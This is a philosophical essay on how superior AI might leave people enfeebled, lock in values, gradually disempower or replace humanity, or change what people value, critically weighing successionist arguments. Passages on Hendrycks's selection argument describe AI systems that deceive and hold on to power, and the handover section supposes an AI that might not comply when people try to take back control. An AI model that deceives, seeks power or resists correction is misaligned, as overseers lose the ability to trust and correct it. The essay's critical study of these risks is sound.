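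How much severance matters depends on which effects people count. The researcher's work was pointless if only the vaccine counts, but if it also matters that she or her students understood the disease, she achieved something no AI could have achieved for her. Daily Philosophy's *Should We Fear Technological Unemployment?* describes another answer, in which people avoid becoming "passive beneficiaries" by integrating technology into themselves. Danaher (2019) also considers this option in *Automation and Utopia* and finds it less attractive than it first appears. He still wants to hasten the end of work, which he thinks is bad for most people most of the time, while limiting the damage automation does to the rest of life.

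### From passive people to a stagnant society

In *The Rise of the Robots and the Crisis of Moral Patiency*, Danaher tries to show how letting machines do everything could grow from one person's habit into a social problem. He distinguishes moral agents, who can understand moral rules and take responsibility for what they do, from moral patients, whom others can help or harm; adults are both. He compares agency to a muscle that wastes away without exercise, and fears that AI will give people fewer and fewer occasions to use it.

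Danaher concedes that losing one outlet would do little damage. Someone who no longer drives can put the same attention into something else, and someone who no longer works might go into politics. His argument therefore depends on people losing several outlets at once. AI takes over jobs, and a basic income replaces the wage but not the chance to contribute. In government, officials still sign the decisions, but an official is only a "rubber stamp" if they refuse someone welfare because an algorithm flagged possible fraud and they can't understand why it did. In private life, apps choose partners and plan exercise. Liberal democracies justify rights largely by people's capacity to run their own lives, so he expects those rights to seem less important as people use that capacity less.

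Chan, in *The Rise of Artificial Intelligence and the Crisis of Moral Passivity*, replies that Danaher assumes two things he needs to support: that AI will otherwise be friendly, and that people will largely give in to the temptation to over-rely on it. Danaher can treat the first as a condition of his argument and limit his conclusion to worlds with friendly AI, where stagnation is the main concern. The second is a prediction about behaviour, which he supports with trends visible in 2017 and a general appeal to psychological bias. This evidence makes widespread passivity a reasonable worry, but it isn't enough to show that passivity is likely.

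Widespread passivity would not by itself amount to stagnation, because a small minority has always done most of the science and written most of the books, and it could carry on. Society as a whole would stop developing only if this minority shrank too. That could happen because its members come from the majority. Future physicists first need to encounter physics at school, from a teacher who knows the subject, and later they need junior posts where they can learn from their mistakes. If schools and employers stopped providing these, the minority would shrink even if as many people were interested in physics as before.

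### Value lock-in

A society's values can also stop developing. In value lock-in, one set of values controls the future and people can hardly change it. This can happen without enfeeblement, and enfeeblement without it, since a locked-in society might have excellent engineers and an enfeebled one might keep changing its values. Lock-in does harm by preserving whatever the values got wrong. Danaher, following the philosopher David Gunkel, describes moral progress as largely a struggle to recognise the agency of others, such as slaves and women. A lock-in in 1700 would have stopped that struggle before most of its successes.

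*AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, is the best-known argument that AGI would make lasting lock-in feasible. Past regimes have ended because rulers died and their heirs disagreed with them, later generations reinterpreted the founding texts, soldiers refused to fire, or rivals won wars or set a better example. AI could weaken all of these causes. Software doesn't die of old age, and a system that held the founders' values could settle disputes about their meaning centuries later. Machines could do the policing, and a regime with a large enough lead might have no rivals.

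Digital copying helps a regime preserve its values because copies can be used to correct each other. Suppose a regime stores its values in five places, each with an independent 1% chance of corruption before the next check, and restores all five to the majority version. Errors get through only if at least three copies are corrupted before the same check, and the probability of that is about 1 in 100,000. This protects against accidental corruption but doesn't correct mistakes in the original.

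Lock-in is also possible when change is merely very unlikely. If a regime has a constant chance *q* of falling each year, its chance of lasting *n* years is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. At 1% a year, it has a 37% chance of surviving a century and about a 0.004% chance of surviving a millennium. At 0.001% a year, it has a 99% chance of surviving a millennium. Lock-in therefore depends on whether AI could push the yearly risk that low, and no past regime provides a basis for estimating this.

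It would take the failure of several institutions to get there.

| Institution | How it lets values change | What its failure would look like |
|---|---|---|
| Elections | Voters can remove a government | Governments change, but the AI systems keep the old goals |
| Legislatures and courts | They can amend or reinterpret the law | The rules forbid amendment, or an AI has the last word on their meaning |
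| Army, police and civil service | People can refuse orders | Machines carry out the orders |
| Schools, universities and the press | People learn to question received opinion | Everyone learns from systems with the same values |
| Separate states | Other societies show that alternatives work | One power dominates, or all states adopt the same system |

A sudden takeover could make all five fail at once, but Vinding points out that lock-in could also happen under slow growth. He expects AI capabilities to be spread across many systems rather than concentrated in one, and thinks regions might govern themselves differently. That would make worldwide lock-in harder, because the last row of the table could then fail only through agreement or imitation.

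Russell's proposed design for AI would work against lock-in. His machines would try to satisfy human preferences while remaining uncertain about them, and would learn about them from human behaviour, so they would have reason to let people change their minds. Enfeeblement complicates this, because people who choose the easy option every day give the machines evidence that they want ease. Russell expects a well-designed machine to infer that, in the long run, people do not want to be enfeebled. But the machine would have to infer this from something other than their daily choices, and after several generations of dependence people might no longer object to being enfeebled.

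### Three replies

People usually answer fears of stagnation by saying that earlier tools freed effort for harder work. Danaher accepts that cars extended what people could do, and objects only when the car no longer needs a driver. The answer works as long as there is harder work that people do better than machines, or that people and machines do better together than machines do alone. If AI surpasses people at everything, there is no work left that people do better. People and machines might still do better together for a while, but not under the "human obsolescence" definition of superintelligence, on which adding people achieves nothing more. Past experience with tools is therefore poor evidence about complete automation, even though it is good evidence about partial automation.

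People also learn for reasons other than usefulness. Danaher makes this point about an episode of the cartoon *Futurama* in which robot lovers end civilisation because people had pursued all art and science to attract a mate. He calls the episode's argument unsound, partly because art and science may be rewarding in themselves. The same objection counts against Russell's view that people learn because they must. With superior AI, though, the objection holds only if enough people enjoy the subjects that society most needs them to understand. Many people study chess for pleasure, but it is less clear who would study the auditing of welfare algorithms for the same reason.

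According to a summary by the education writer Stephen Downes, Danaher has argued that people could welcome their own obsolescence in a culture that freed them from "the yoke of external standards". Such a culture would spare people the humiliation of losing to machines, but it would also remove many of the grades, prizes and expectations that, in Russell's view, get people to learn at all. Anyone who agrees with Russell about motivation should therefore be wary of Danaher's remedy.

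The third reply is that AI could teach. A patient tutor that knew every subject and every pupil's weaknesses would make learning far easier, which might make up for a weaker incentive. The AI would sometimes have to refuse to give the answer, and people would have to keep using it even when another system would answer at once. Russell's machines would behave like a parent who stops tying a child's shoelaces. Adults, however, might reasonably ask who authorised a machine to decide what they should do for themselves. They could choose in advance which kinds of help the AI should withhold, much as people hire a trainer to make them do exercises they would otherwise skip.

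People taught by AI must also be able to disagree with it. If a single system taught all the economists who later checked its economic advice, their approval would be weak evidence that the advice was sound. The reply is more convincing if pupils learn from several independently built systems, and from some human teachers and old books.

### Schools, elections and research

A forum essay, *When does AI threaten the meaning of human activities?*, warns that schools may go on awarding grades after pupils have stopped doing the hard work behind them. A school could then report excellent results while its pupils learned less each year. If the stagnation argument is even partly right, schools need some assessments without AI, and governments need to decide which skills to preserve. The best candidates, which need not be skills that employers pay for, are those whose loss would take a long time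 to notice and reverse, such as the ability to check a statistical argument or read a law closely. It might be enough to keep a few thousand people properly trained in each.

Elections could continue with high turnout and real changes of government and still decide very little. This would happen if the rubber-stamping Danaher describes spread from welfare offices to cabinets, because every party would approve much the same recommendations once in office. A fair test is whether a minister could reject an AI's advice and give reasons that other people could assess. Requiring officials to write down their own judgement before seeing the AI's would help preserve that ability, but it would slow decisions somewhat. It would also make some decisions worse if officials stuck to their own view when the AI was more reliable.

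Research might never look stagnant, because AI could be making discoveries faster than ever, but people would lose the choice of what to discover. In Forster's story, a committee outlaws attempts to outrun the sun in aeroplanes after a series of terrible accidents, and scientists retreat to problems they are certain of solving. Something similar might happen without a ban if funders came to favour the questions on which AI made the quickest progress. *How AI Fails Us* objects to the pursuit of autonomous general AI partly because it "necessarily implies centralizing decision-making authority", and argues for spending research money on more varied and decentralised technology. "Necessarily" is too strong, since Vinding's scattered and competing AI systems are at least possible. But a funding body that wanted to keep choosing its own questions would have reason to pay for tools that show people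 their reasoning, and to keep some human researchers working on problems that AI could solve faster.

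## Replacement: the arguments that AI would or should take over

People who no longer understand their machines could still own them, hold elections and give orders. Under replacement, they would lose these powers too. Some writers predict that competition and incentives will lead to replacement, while others recommend it because they think it would be good. Someone who dreads replacement can still believe the prediction, and the recommendation could be right even if nobody ever acted on it.

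The computer scientist Richard Sutton, a Turing Award winner, conflates whether AI will take over with whether it should. Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* quotes his view that "succession to AI is inevitable" and that people should not resist it. Even if succession is inevitable, it doesn't follow that people shouldn't resist it. Death is also inevitable, but people still go to the doctor because they care when and how they die.

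### From Butler's letter to natural selection

The prediction that machines would take over is older than the computer. In June 1863 the novelist Samuel Butler described the lever, the wedge and the pulley as early forms of "mechanical life" in *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter to a New Zealand newspaper. He thought machines were gaining ground even though they depended on people to reproduce, because more people every day were spending their lives tending and improving them. The Marginalian (2022) quotes his conclusion that their "real supremacy over the world and its inhabitants" was only a question of time.

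It isn't clear how seriously Samuel Butler meant his prediction that machines would take over. He returned to the idea in his novel *Erewhon*, but told Charles Darwin in a letter of 11 May 1872 that the chapter on machines only showed how a little ingenuity and distortion could defend an absurd proposition. In his account, people improve machines because it pays and become dependent on them as a side effect, so the machines don't need to want anything. Most later versions of the prediction rely on the same mechanism.

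The mathematician I. J. Good added the idea of self-improvement. In 1965 he argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, which would start an "intelligence explosion". At the time he thought human survival depended on building one early. *The human era is ending* (Gray, 2023) recounts that by 1998 Good suspected "survival" should read "extinction", because international competition would prevent people from stopping the machines. In 1965 Good had called the machine the last invention people would ever need to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Gray's quotation leaves out that proviso. Good's later pessimism amounts to doubting that rival states would wait until they were sure the machine met this condition.

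Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that competition subjects AI systems to natural selection. Selection occurs wherever things vary, pass on their traits and spread at different rates because of those traits. AI systems vary, developers copy features of successful systems into new ones, and companies and armies adopt the systems that get results. Hendrycks expects this to favour systems that take over human roles, deceive when deception works and hold on to power.

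A small advantage is enough for dishonest AI systems to become the majority, even if nobody wants them to. If 1% of systems mislead customers, and their numbers grow by half each year relative to the honest ones, they will be the majority after 12 years.

The biologist Richard Dawkins supported the general principle at a forum in Seoul in September 2026. Thu Vân reports in *AI may one day carry torch of human culture, says Richard Dawkins* that he said Darwinian selection "inevitably follows" wherever something replicates itself. But the principle doesn't determine which traits selection favours. People made dogs tamer than wolves, for example, by breeding from the tame ones. If customers could detect misleading AI systems and courts punished their makers, selection would favour honesty. Hendrycks accepts that people can change the pressures and proposes ways to do it. His argument is therefore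 strongest where deception is hard to detect and buyers have little choice, as in an arms race, and much weaker for an AI tax adviser whose mistakes are discovered every year.

### Gradual disempowerment in the economy, culture and the state

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, give the most complete account of how AI could replace humans without a plot or a sudden leap in capability. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve human interests fairly well because people deliberately steer them, by voting, shopping and striking, and because these systems need human work and thought to function. This dependence on people is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it. If AI did the work, the dependence would disappear, and people's deliberate steering would weaken too.

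In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, and labour has received about 60% of national income for over a century. Companies supply coffee because people can pay for it, and most people can pay because somebody pays them to work. If AI did the work, that money would go elsewhere. No company would have to wish its staff any harm, since those that insisted on human decisions would lose business to those that did not. The process can even begin before the machines are good enough. Students and employers stop investing in a skill once they expect AI to take it over, which brings forward the day when AI does. (How far wages would fall is a question for economic models.)

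Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In the relative form, people may be richer than ever but direct a shrinking part of the economy. In the absolute form, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until people struggle to afford necessities, though entertainment might be nearly free.

The argument about culture is also evolutionary. Ideas and customs compete for followers, and one that ruins its followers tends to disappear with them. This has set a rough limit on how harmful a lasting ideology could be. AI systems that write, recommend and read could keep an idea in circulation whatever it did to people. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and the text entered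 the training data of later models. Models from other companies can now take on the same character after a few lines of prompting. This shows that AI can help preserve a cultural pattern, but it is weak evidence that a culture could survive without human followers, because people who found Sydney fascinating also helped spread it.

States have needed citizens as taxpayers, soldiers and clerks, which gave rulers a reason to educate them and grant them rights. Kulveit and colleagues compare an AI-funded state to "rentier states", which live on oil or similar income and have less need to listen to their people. But a country's institutions when the money arrives probably matter a great deal. Norway, for example, was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Unlike oil, AI could also police the streets and draft laws so complex that citizens would need another AI to read them.

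A loss in one of the three areas makes the others harder to defend. In a country where AI does most of the office work, parliament might tax the AI companies and pay every citizen an income. That would solve the immediate problem, but citizens would then depend on the state for money while the state no longer needed their taxes, and the finance minister would listen to the companies that fund it. The same companies might run the assistants from which most voters get their news. If a government later proposed to cut the income, voters would have no jobs from which to strike, and they would learn about the plan from assistants whose owners would benefit from it.

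Kulveit and colleagues call the parliament's first step a shifted burden, because using a healthy institution to make up for a failing one puts more weight on the healthy one just as it comes under pressure too. They also point out that institutions can corrupt each other as easily as restrain each other. The tobacco industry, for example, used its money for decades to influence both the law and public attitudes to smoking.

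### Whether ownership, law or loyal AI would prevent it

An obvious objection is that the profits go to the machines' owners, who are people. If every citizen held shares in AI companies, they could all live well without wages. Kulveit and colleagues accept that people might prosper this way but still expect their influence to shrink. A simple calculation shows how both could be true. Suppose that capital earns 10% a year, that households own half of it and spend three percentage points of their return, and that the owners of the other half reinvest everything. After 50 years the households are about 29 times richer, but their share of the capital has fallen from 50% to 20%.

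The result depends on who the other owners are. If they are thrifty billionaires, power has become concentrated among a few people, which is a serious problem but not replacement. Replacement happens only if AI systems own the capital or make all the decisions for owners who can't follow those decisions. Kulveit and colleagues raise the possibility that some AI systems could in effect own themselves. A legislature that wanted to preserve human ownership could start by refusing AI systems the right to hold property, though this wouldn't stop owners from approving whatever their AI suggests.

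People also write the laws and would presumably notice what was happening, but Kulveit and colleagues reply that noticing isn't enough, since any company or country that held back would fall behind the rest. Governments have sometimes overcome this kind of problem. They agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and many have banned human cloning. But the harm in those cases was easy to describe, whereas relative disempowerment would look like an economic boom. Kulveit and colleagues therefore want governments to track AI's share of the economy, the proportion of major corporate decisions that AI makes, and how much of what people read and watch comes mainly from AI. They admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

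The most hopeful objection is that aligned AI, meaning AI that does what people want, could defend human interests. Every citizen could have an adviser that read the small print and warned them before a bad law passed. Kulveit and colleagues reply that society could drift even if every system followed its instructions perfectly, since an AI that works faithfully for a company will help it replace its staff. This reply is good if AI serves whoever pays for it, but less convincing if many systems serve the public and help voters agree on common rules, because the drift is driven by a failure to coordinate. The difficulty would then be to get such systems built and to give them enough computing power to compete with the AI advisers of ministries and corporations.

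*Reframing AI Loss of Control* defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and points out that people can lose this without any AI gaining it. It also summarises the philosopher Adam Bales's three kinds of disempowerment, in which AI might exercise power over people, undermine their ability to get what they want, or play the main part in deciding humanity's future. Relative disempowerment could involve only the third kind. People with comfortable and free private lives might not mind that, so anyone who calls it a catastrophe has to argue that collective self-government matters for its own sake or that comfort wouldn't last without it.

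On the whole, the gradual account is convincing about which way incentives push. Its prediction that the loss would be worldwide and permanent is much less convincing, because every country would have to fail to protect its citizens' influence and never recover it.

### The arguments for a successor

According to the journalist Sigal Samuel, successionists believe that AI, as humanity's heir, could become morally superior to humans, so they think it wrong to restrain AI or even to align it with human values. The philosopher Émile Torres quotes this definition in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading* (2026). Samuel's Vox report on the movement, *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), opens with a dissenter, the former congressman Brad Carson, who says he wants AI to be "a tool that allows human flourishing".

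Three arguments for succession deserve a full statement. The philosopher Eric Dietrich, in *After The Humans Are Gone* (2007), starts from human wrongdoing:

1. Humans do terrible harm to other species and to one another.
2. Much of this harm has evolutionary causes that education cannot remove.
3. Machines could preserve what is good about humanity, such as art and science, without the rest.
4. So people should build such machines and then allow themselves to go extinct.

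Derek Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017) doesn't require humans to be wicked:

1. If people can give future generations a much better world at a comparatively low cost to themselves, they have a strong moral reason to do it.
2. They will probably be able to design artificial creatures whose lives go much better than human lives.
3. The planet's resources are limited, and humans use resources that could support those better lives.
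4. So people should bring about their own extinction and leave the resources to the artificial creatures.

Daniel Faggella, who promotes the idea of a "worthy successor", appeals to capacities more than to happiness. He means an intelligence so capable and so morally valuable that people would gladly let it decide the future of life. Shapiro (2026), in *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*, a critical account by a former believer, describes Faggella's central notion of "potentia" as roughly the spark of life. The argument then runs as follows:

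1. What matters most is that potentia continues and grows.
2. AI could carry it much further than humans can.
3. So people have a duty to create such a successor and then step aside.

Faggella's first premise is the hardest to accept. If potentia includes consciousness and the capacity for a good life, his argument faces the same questions as Shiller's. If it is mainly the power to survive and expand, the premise implies that a sufficiently capable virus would have a claim on the planet.

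The weak point in Dietrich's argument is his second premise. He cites evidence that having a stepfather is the best predictor of whether a child suffers abuse, and explains it by comparison with langur monkeys, whose new dominant males kill their predecessors' infants. But a strong predictor of a rare event can still be wrong nearly every time. If 1 in 100,000 fathers killed a child and the rate for stepfathers were a hundred times higher, 999 out of 1,000 stepfathers would still never kill a child. An evolved tendency can also respond to circumstances. Homicide rates in western Europe fell more than tenfold between the late Middle Ages and the twentieth century, too quickly for genetic change to explain. If people did build machines as kind as those he describes, the machines could also help humans behave better, so humans would have less reason to disappear.

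The forum essay *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025) offers a different explanation for such views. It argues that AI progress is painful to think about, and that an ideology which presents replacement as desirable, heroic or inevitable will spread because it relieves that pain. That may be true, but a sound argument could become popular for the same reason, so the premises still need to be tested directly.

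### Whether the successor would be conscious

All three arguments lose most of their appeal if nobody would be there to enjoy the better world. In The Intrinsic Perspective's *How to prevent the coming inhuman future*, the neuroscientist Erik Hoel raises this objection, arguing that something can be intelligent without being conscious. He relies on John Searle's "Chinese room", in which a man who knows no Chinese follows a rulebook to give fluent answers to Chinese messages without understanding either. Hoel reports that fewer than 18% of philosophers in a 2020 survey thought the room understood Chinese. He also cites integrated information theory, which ties consciousness to the way a system combines information. On this theory, a perfect computer simulation of a brain might behave exactly like the original but feel nothing.

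This shows that a brilliant, unconscious AI is possible, not that it is likely. A reader of Hoel's essay objects that no single neuron understands anything either, so the question is whether the whole room does. Gray sees no obstacle in principle to machine minds. He argues that if minds evolved in the material world, matter can be self-aware, and a mind in a machine is no more mysterious than one in a cat.

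In *The human biological advantage over AI*, Stewart (2024) goes further than Hoel and says that even a conscious AI would be unfit to lead. He argues that ethics requires people to feel the consequences of what they do, and that only a biological nervous system makes this possible. A machine might be kind only as a strategy, and stop as soon as its calculations favoured something else. This is a fair warning against relying on good behaviour alone. But Stewart doesn't adequately support his claim that nobody could manufacture or simulate such a nervous system. Feelings also don't guarantee decency, as the history that troubles Dietrich shows.

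The more practical problem is that nobody knows how to check whether an AI successor is conscious. Hoel and Johannes Kleiner argue that a theory which equates consciousness with behaviour can never fail a test, because under that theory the two can never differ. If they are right, conversation, however good, could not show that a successor was conscious.

Shiller's argument can include uncertainty about whether the successors would be conscious. Let *p* be the probability that they are, *a* the value of their world if they are, and *h* the value of the human world they replace. Replacement has the higher expected value only if *p* × *a* > *h*. If the successors' world would be three times as good as ours, *p* has to exceed one in three, but if it would be a thousand times as good, *p* only has to exceed one in a thousand. Some readers will take such a low threshold as a reason to distrust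 the method.

Even someone who trusts Shiller's argument has a strong reason to wait. If the future could last a million years, spending a century on understanding consciousness would use 0.01% of it, while handing over to AI too early could lose everything. Shiller's premises therefore support a long delay, unless the chance to build good successors is about to disappear.

### Whether value is impartial between species

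Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, which excerpts a Wall Street Journal essay on successionists, quotes Sutton's remark that there isn't "anything sacred about human DNA". Most people could agree with this, since they wouldn't need to know a thoughtful alien's genome to decide whether it was wrong to hurt it.

Hoel regards humanness, rather than DNA, as a moral good in itself, and proposes a Shakespeare test for any imagined future. A future passes if something in Shakespeare still describes the people who live in it and they can still appreciate Shakespeare. Hoel thinks a future of unconscious machines fails, as do futures in which genetically designed people despise ordinary humans or all minds merge into one. He wants a future that passes, though it would also keep humanity's wars and prejudices.

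The test expresses well what many people fear losing, but it has two weaknesses. First, a machine might seem to pass it, since Dawkins says that AI systems gave him comments on his novel like those of a refined literature professor. Hoel would answer that an unconscious machine appreciates Shakespeare no more than a wall with "I LOVE SHAKESPEARE" sprayed on it, but then the test depends again on whether the machine is conscious, which nobody can check. Second, Hoel maintains that we can't learn anything interesting about inhuman societies from human ethics. If so, he can't call those societies horrors, only say that a person alive now has no reason to work for them.

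The philosophers Andrea Lavazza and Murilo Vilaça ask in *Human Extinction and AI* (2024) what would be best if climate change or an incurable virus made human extinction unavoidable. They too think humanity has intrinsic value and that people should protect it from extinction, but if that were impossible, machines that carried on something of human life might be better than nothing. The idea of an heir is reasonable in this case, though having an heir is not a reason for humanity to die out.

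### Whether a better successor justifies ending human lives

Shiller's argument needs more than impartiality between species, which means giving equal weight to the interests of everyone who exists, whatever they are made of. It also needs the claim that people should make room for better-off beings who don't exist yet. That claim is doubtful, since being able to raise an unusually happy child doesn't give a couple a right to their neighbours' house.

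Whether extinction would have a "comparatively low cost", as Shiller's first premise requires, also depends on how it happens. Killing everyone would not fit that description, so the premise better suits an extinction in which people stop having children. Nobody would die early, and the children never conceived would not exist to be harmed. But the living would lose a good deal. Many want children, and much of what people work for, from cathedrals to medical research, makes sense to them because others will continue it. A successionist could reply that the machines would continue it. That would not console people who hoped for grandchildren, though it would console those who care only that somebody cures malaria.

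Sutton compares AI systems to children and asks whether parents would want a button to switch off a child who did the wrong thing. The comparison supports treating conscious AI decently, but not letting AI replace its makers. Children take over from their parents because the parents grow old, and the law doesn't allow children to force them out sooner.

### Who could consent

A voluntary handover to AI would require humanity to make a collective choice. Gray argues that humanity "understood as a collective agent" doesn't exist and that there are only multitudes of people with conflicting purposes. He uses this argument to explain why nobody can steer AI, but it counts equally against Dietrich's talk of what "we" should do. If 99.99% of eight billion people agreed to leave the future to machines, 800,000 would still have refused. A majority can normally overrule a minority because the minority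 can try again at the next election, but extinction would remove that chance.

In practice, a much smaller group might decide. In *Handing over humanity*, the scientist and writer Ruxandra Teslo (2026) describes an employee of a large AI laboratory who expected an AI, hopefully a benevolent one, to rule humanity permanently. He didn't want this, but he saw no other option and preferred it to everyone dying. After three weeks in San Francisco, Teslo found such views common there. This is one newcomer's impression, and the views show resignation more than conviction, but resignation among the people who build the systems could have much the same effect.

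### Extinction, merging and being kept

Replacement can leave people dead, changed or looked after. Critics of successionism sometimes overlook the possibility that people will be changed. Torres argues that many influential technologists reject rule by AI but still want "posthumans" to replace the human species. These technologists hope to become posthuman themselves by merging their minds with machines or uploading them to computers. Torres considers this a form of extinction too. Someone who expects to survive the process would disagree, and that dispute is as much about personal identity as about AI.

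Hoel argues that the most extreme kind of merging, a global mind, might be less like a community than like the death of billions of people. Surgeons once treated severe epilepsy by cutting the bundle of nerves between the two halves of the brain, and some patients afterwards behaved as if they had two minds. One hand might unbutton a shirt while the other tried to put it on. If cutting connections can divide one consciousness, Hoel reasons, adding enough connections between two brains could fuse two into one. This argument applies to very close links between brains and gives little reason to fear an implant that improves someone's memory.

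Many people in Teslo's account hope that AI would keep humans around. The commentator Michael Parekh (2026), in *AI: 'Handoverism'*, reports a new word, "handoverism", for the idea that humanity will or should hand control of its future to AI gently and by choice. The biophysicist Gregory Stock (2026), in *'We're the best servants anyone could dream of!'*, thinks a superintelligence would not need to get rid of people because they are so useful. This is reassuring only as long as people remain useful. The number of horses fell sharply once tractors and cars did their work.

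In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer asks what it would be like to be kept by even a completely devoted keeper. He imagines that ants have somehow aligned humans with their interests, and tells the story in seven short memoirs by the humans. At first the humans build bridges for the colonies and spear anteaters. They never develop science, so they can do nothing when a disease kills the ants. Humans who get satisfaction from killing anteaters learn to farm the animals and release them beside the colonies, so that there are anteaters to kill.

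Tighter rules prevent this but make the humans less useful. Humans who are only allowed to give information can't explain infection to an ant. Those who are only allowed to do things ants would recognise can lead sick ants away but can't use an antifungal drug.

The last two memoirs are the most relevant to being kept. In the sixth, the anthill is sacred and nobody may alter it, but the humans can do anything else. They fill Mars with laboratories and expand through the galaxy to protect the ants, who don't know what a planet is. In the seventh, a council asks what the ants would want if they could understand what humans understand. It decides that some would like to travel at nearly the speed of light so they could watch other colonies develop faster. Conitzer doubts that the council's question has an answer, since an ant that understood space travel would no longer be much like an ant.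 If the council instead maximised the ants' pleasure, it would be following its own idea of what is good for them.

Conitzer argues that a keeper's devotion doesn't give the ants a say. They can have a keeper whose actions they understand or one that saves them from the fungus, but they can't fully have both. How far this applies to people depends on whether superintelligence would be as far above them as they are above ants. Ants have no language in which anyone could explain a drug to them. Conitzer suspects that some matters would be beyond people too, and points to quantum physics, which remains hard to grasp intuitively after a century. But engineers who lack that intuition still build lasers, and patients choose between treatments whose chemistry they couldn't describe. People might likewise choose well among options they only partly understand, as long as the AI described the consequences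 honestly.

He also raises the possibility that objective moral truths exist and that a superintelligence would discover them. This would make the keeper easier to trust, but people might not like the truths it found. In a footnote he asks whether people would accept it if the right thing were to let humanity gradually go extinct and fill the universe with lizards of a particular kind, which a consistent successionist would have to accept.

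The three versions make different demands:

| Version | What people value | How institutions work | Which technologies people build |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction by choice | The successors' lives or abilities, more than the survival of humanity | Human institutions arrange the handover and then end | Heirs free to set their own goals, and ideally tests for consciousness |
| Merging | The continuation of a mind, whatever it runs on | Courts and electoral rolls have to decide who counts as one person | Brain implants, links between brains, uploading |
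| Being kept | Safety and comfort, more than self-government | People may run local affairs, while AI decides what matters most | AI with a lasting concern for humans, and few means of overruling it |

Extinction can't be undone, and if people merged with AI, there might be nobody left who wanted to separate. People kept under AI rule could in principle take back control, so anyone who favours this kind of handover has reason to set a time limit on it and to train some people to govern without AI. The limit would work only if the AI complied with it, so before agreeing to the handover, people would need good evidence of how the AI behaved when they tried to take power away from it.

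## Reprioritisation: the argument that people would value other things

People would still have to decide what to do all day, whether they kept control of superior machines or lived under a devoted AI keeper. Anyone who recommends reprioritisation has to show that people would still have enough to care about once they stopped prizing what machines do better, and that caring about it would be more than making the best of a defeat.

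### How technology changes what people value

In *Axiological Futurism*, Danaher proposes a systematic study of how values might change. An axiology is a theory of what is good and bad. In his account it includes a list of goods, a view about whose welfare counts, and a ranking of both. People change it by adding or dropping a good, changing whose welfare counts, or ranking the same things differently. Reprioritisation is mostly a change of ranking. Danaher wants to map the possibilities so that people can plan for several of them. He doesn't try to predict which ranking will prevail.

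Danaher expects new ideas and new technologies to change people's values together. He starts from the historian Ian Morris's theory that a society's values depend on how it obtains energy. Foragers had an uncertain food supply, so they shared what they found and prized equality. Farming societies needed heavy manual labour, often done by slaves, and came to regard hierarchy as right. Societies that burn fossil fuels have turned against political and sexual inequality, though less against unequal wealth. Danaher makes a similar argument about intelligence. A society that relies on individuals to solve its problems will prize freedom and responsibility, and one that relies on groups will prize solidarity. One that relies on machines will prize leisure, games and abundance, and will think less of human intelligence.

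Danaher calls this model overly simple. A more specific problem is that machines can push values in opposite directions. He thinks it "probably no accident" that the abolition of slavery followed the industrial revolution, but the cotton gin made slavery more profitable in the American South and made its defenders more determined. Superior AI would probably disrupt how people now rank goods without determining how they would rank them next. Danaher's machine-reliant society prizes both game-playing and idleness, and a society devoted to idleness would be close to stagnation.

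Danaher points out that people's attitudes to moral truths change even if the truths themselves never do. People can also change what they pursue without changing their minds about what is good. Suppose a physician spends 50 hours a week treating patients and 10 with her children. Then AI becomes better than she is at treating the patients, and she gives most of those 60 hours to her children. She may still think curing the sick matters more than reading bedtime stories. She has changed her plans because her work no longer cures anyone who would otherwise have stayed ill. If she came to believe that medicine had never mattered much, her values would have changed, and it would be fair to ask whether she had a good reason.

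### Four kinds of goods in a physician's work

What AI leaves for people to do depends on why they valued an activity. The physician's work contains goods of at least four kinds.

| Kind of good | What superior AI does to it | In the physician's work |
|---|---|---|
| Valued for its result | Supplies more of it without human help | The patient recovers |
| Needs the person's own effort | Removes the practical reason for the effort, but can't make the effort for her | She works out how a failing kidney is straining the heart |
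| Depends on rank | Takes first place in any contest open to machines | She is the best diagnostician in the city, or the first to describe a disease |
| Depends on a relationship | Imitates it, and may do the practical part better | A patient of 20 years wants to hear bad news from her and nobody else |

Rank among people would remain as scarce as it is now. In Clearer Thinking's *The path to utopia* (2024), a podcast interview, the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes two billionaires who each want the largest yacht in the world. If one owns a yacht of 200 metres and the other builds one of 210, the first has to extend his, and no amount of economic growth can satisfy both. Being first to discover something is also a kind of rank, but people would have to compete with machines for it. Even if a medical society reserved its prize for humans, no human could be the first to discover a disease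 that a machine had already found.

Goods that depend on a relationship look safest. Parents treasure a drawing because their own child drew it. But many relationships also rest on practical help. Spencer Greenberg, who interviewed Bostrom for Clearer Thinking, said a friend still preferred discussing her problems with him rather than with an AI, but didn't feel that way about all her friends. The physician's patient may trust her partly because she once cured his pneumonia. A new patient cured by a machine would have less reason to want her at the bedside.

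Her favourite part of the job probably doesn't fit in any one row of the table. She wants patients to recover because of what she did, which combines a result with an effort, so she would face the severance problem even if more patients recovered and she kept all her knowledge. Sorting the goods into separate rows therefore makes the loss look smaller than it is.

### Bostrom's solved world

Bostrom (2024), in *Deep Utopia*, asks what would give life meaning in a "post-instrumental" condition, where human effort serves no practical purpose. He assumes that people build superintelligence safely and use it well, and that technology can reshape human nature. Hammerton (2024), in a review also titled *Deep Utopia*, explains that Bostrom regards the loss of jobs as "shallow redundancy", which a good culture of leisure could remedy. In "deep redundancy", private projects lose their point too. Nobody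 would need to exercise if tiny machines could condition the body overnight, or to study if AI could write knowledge directly into the brain.

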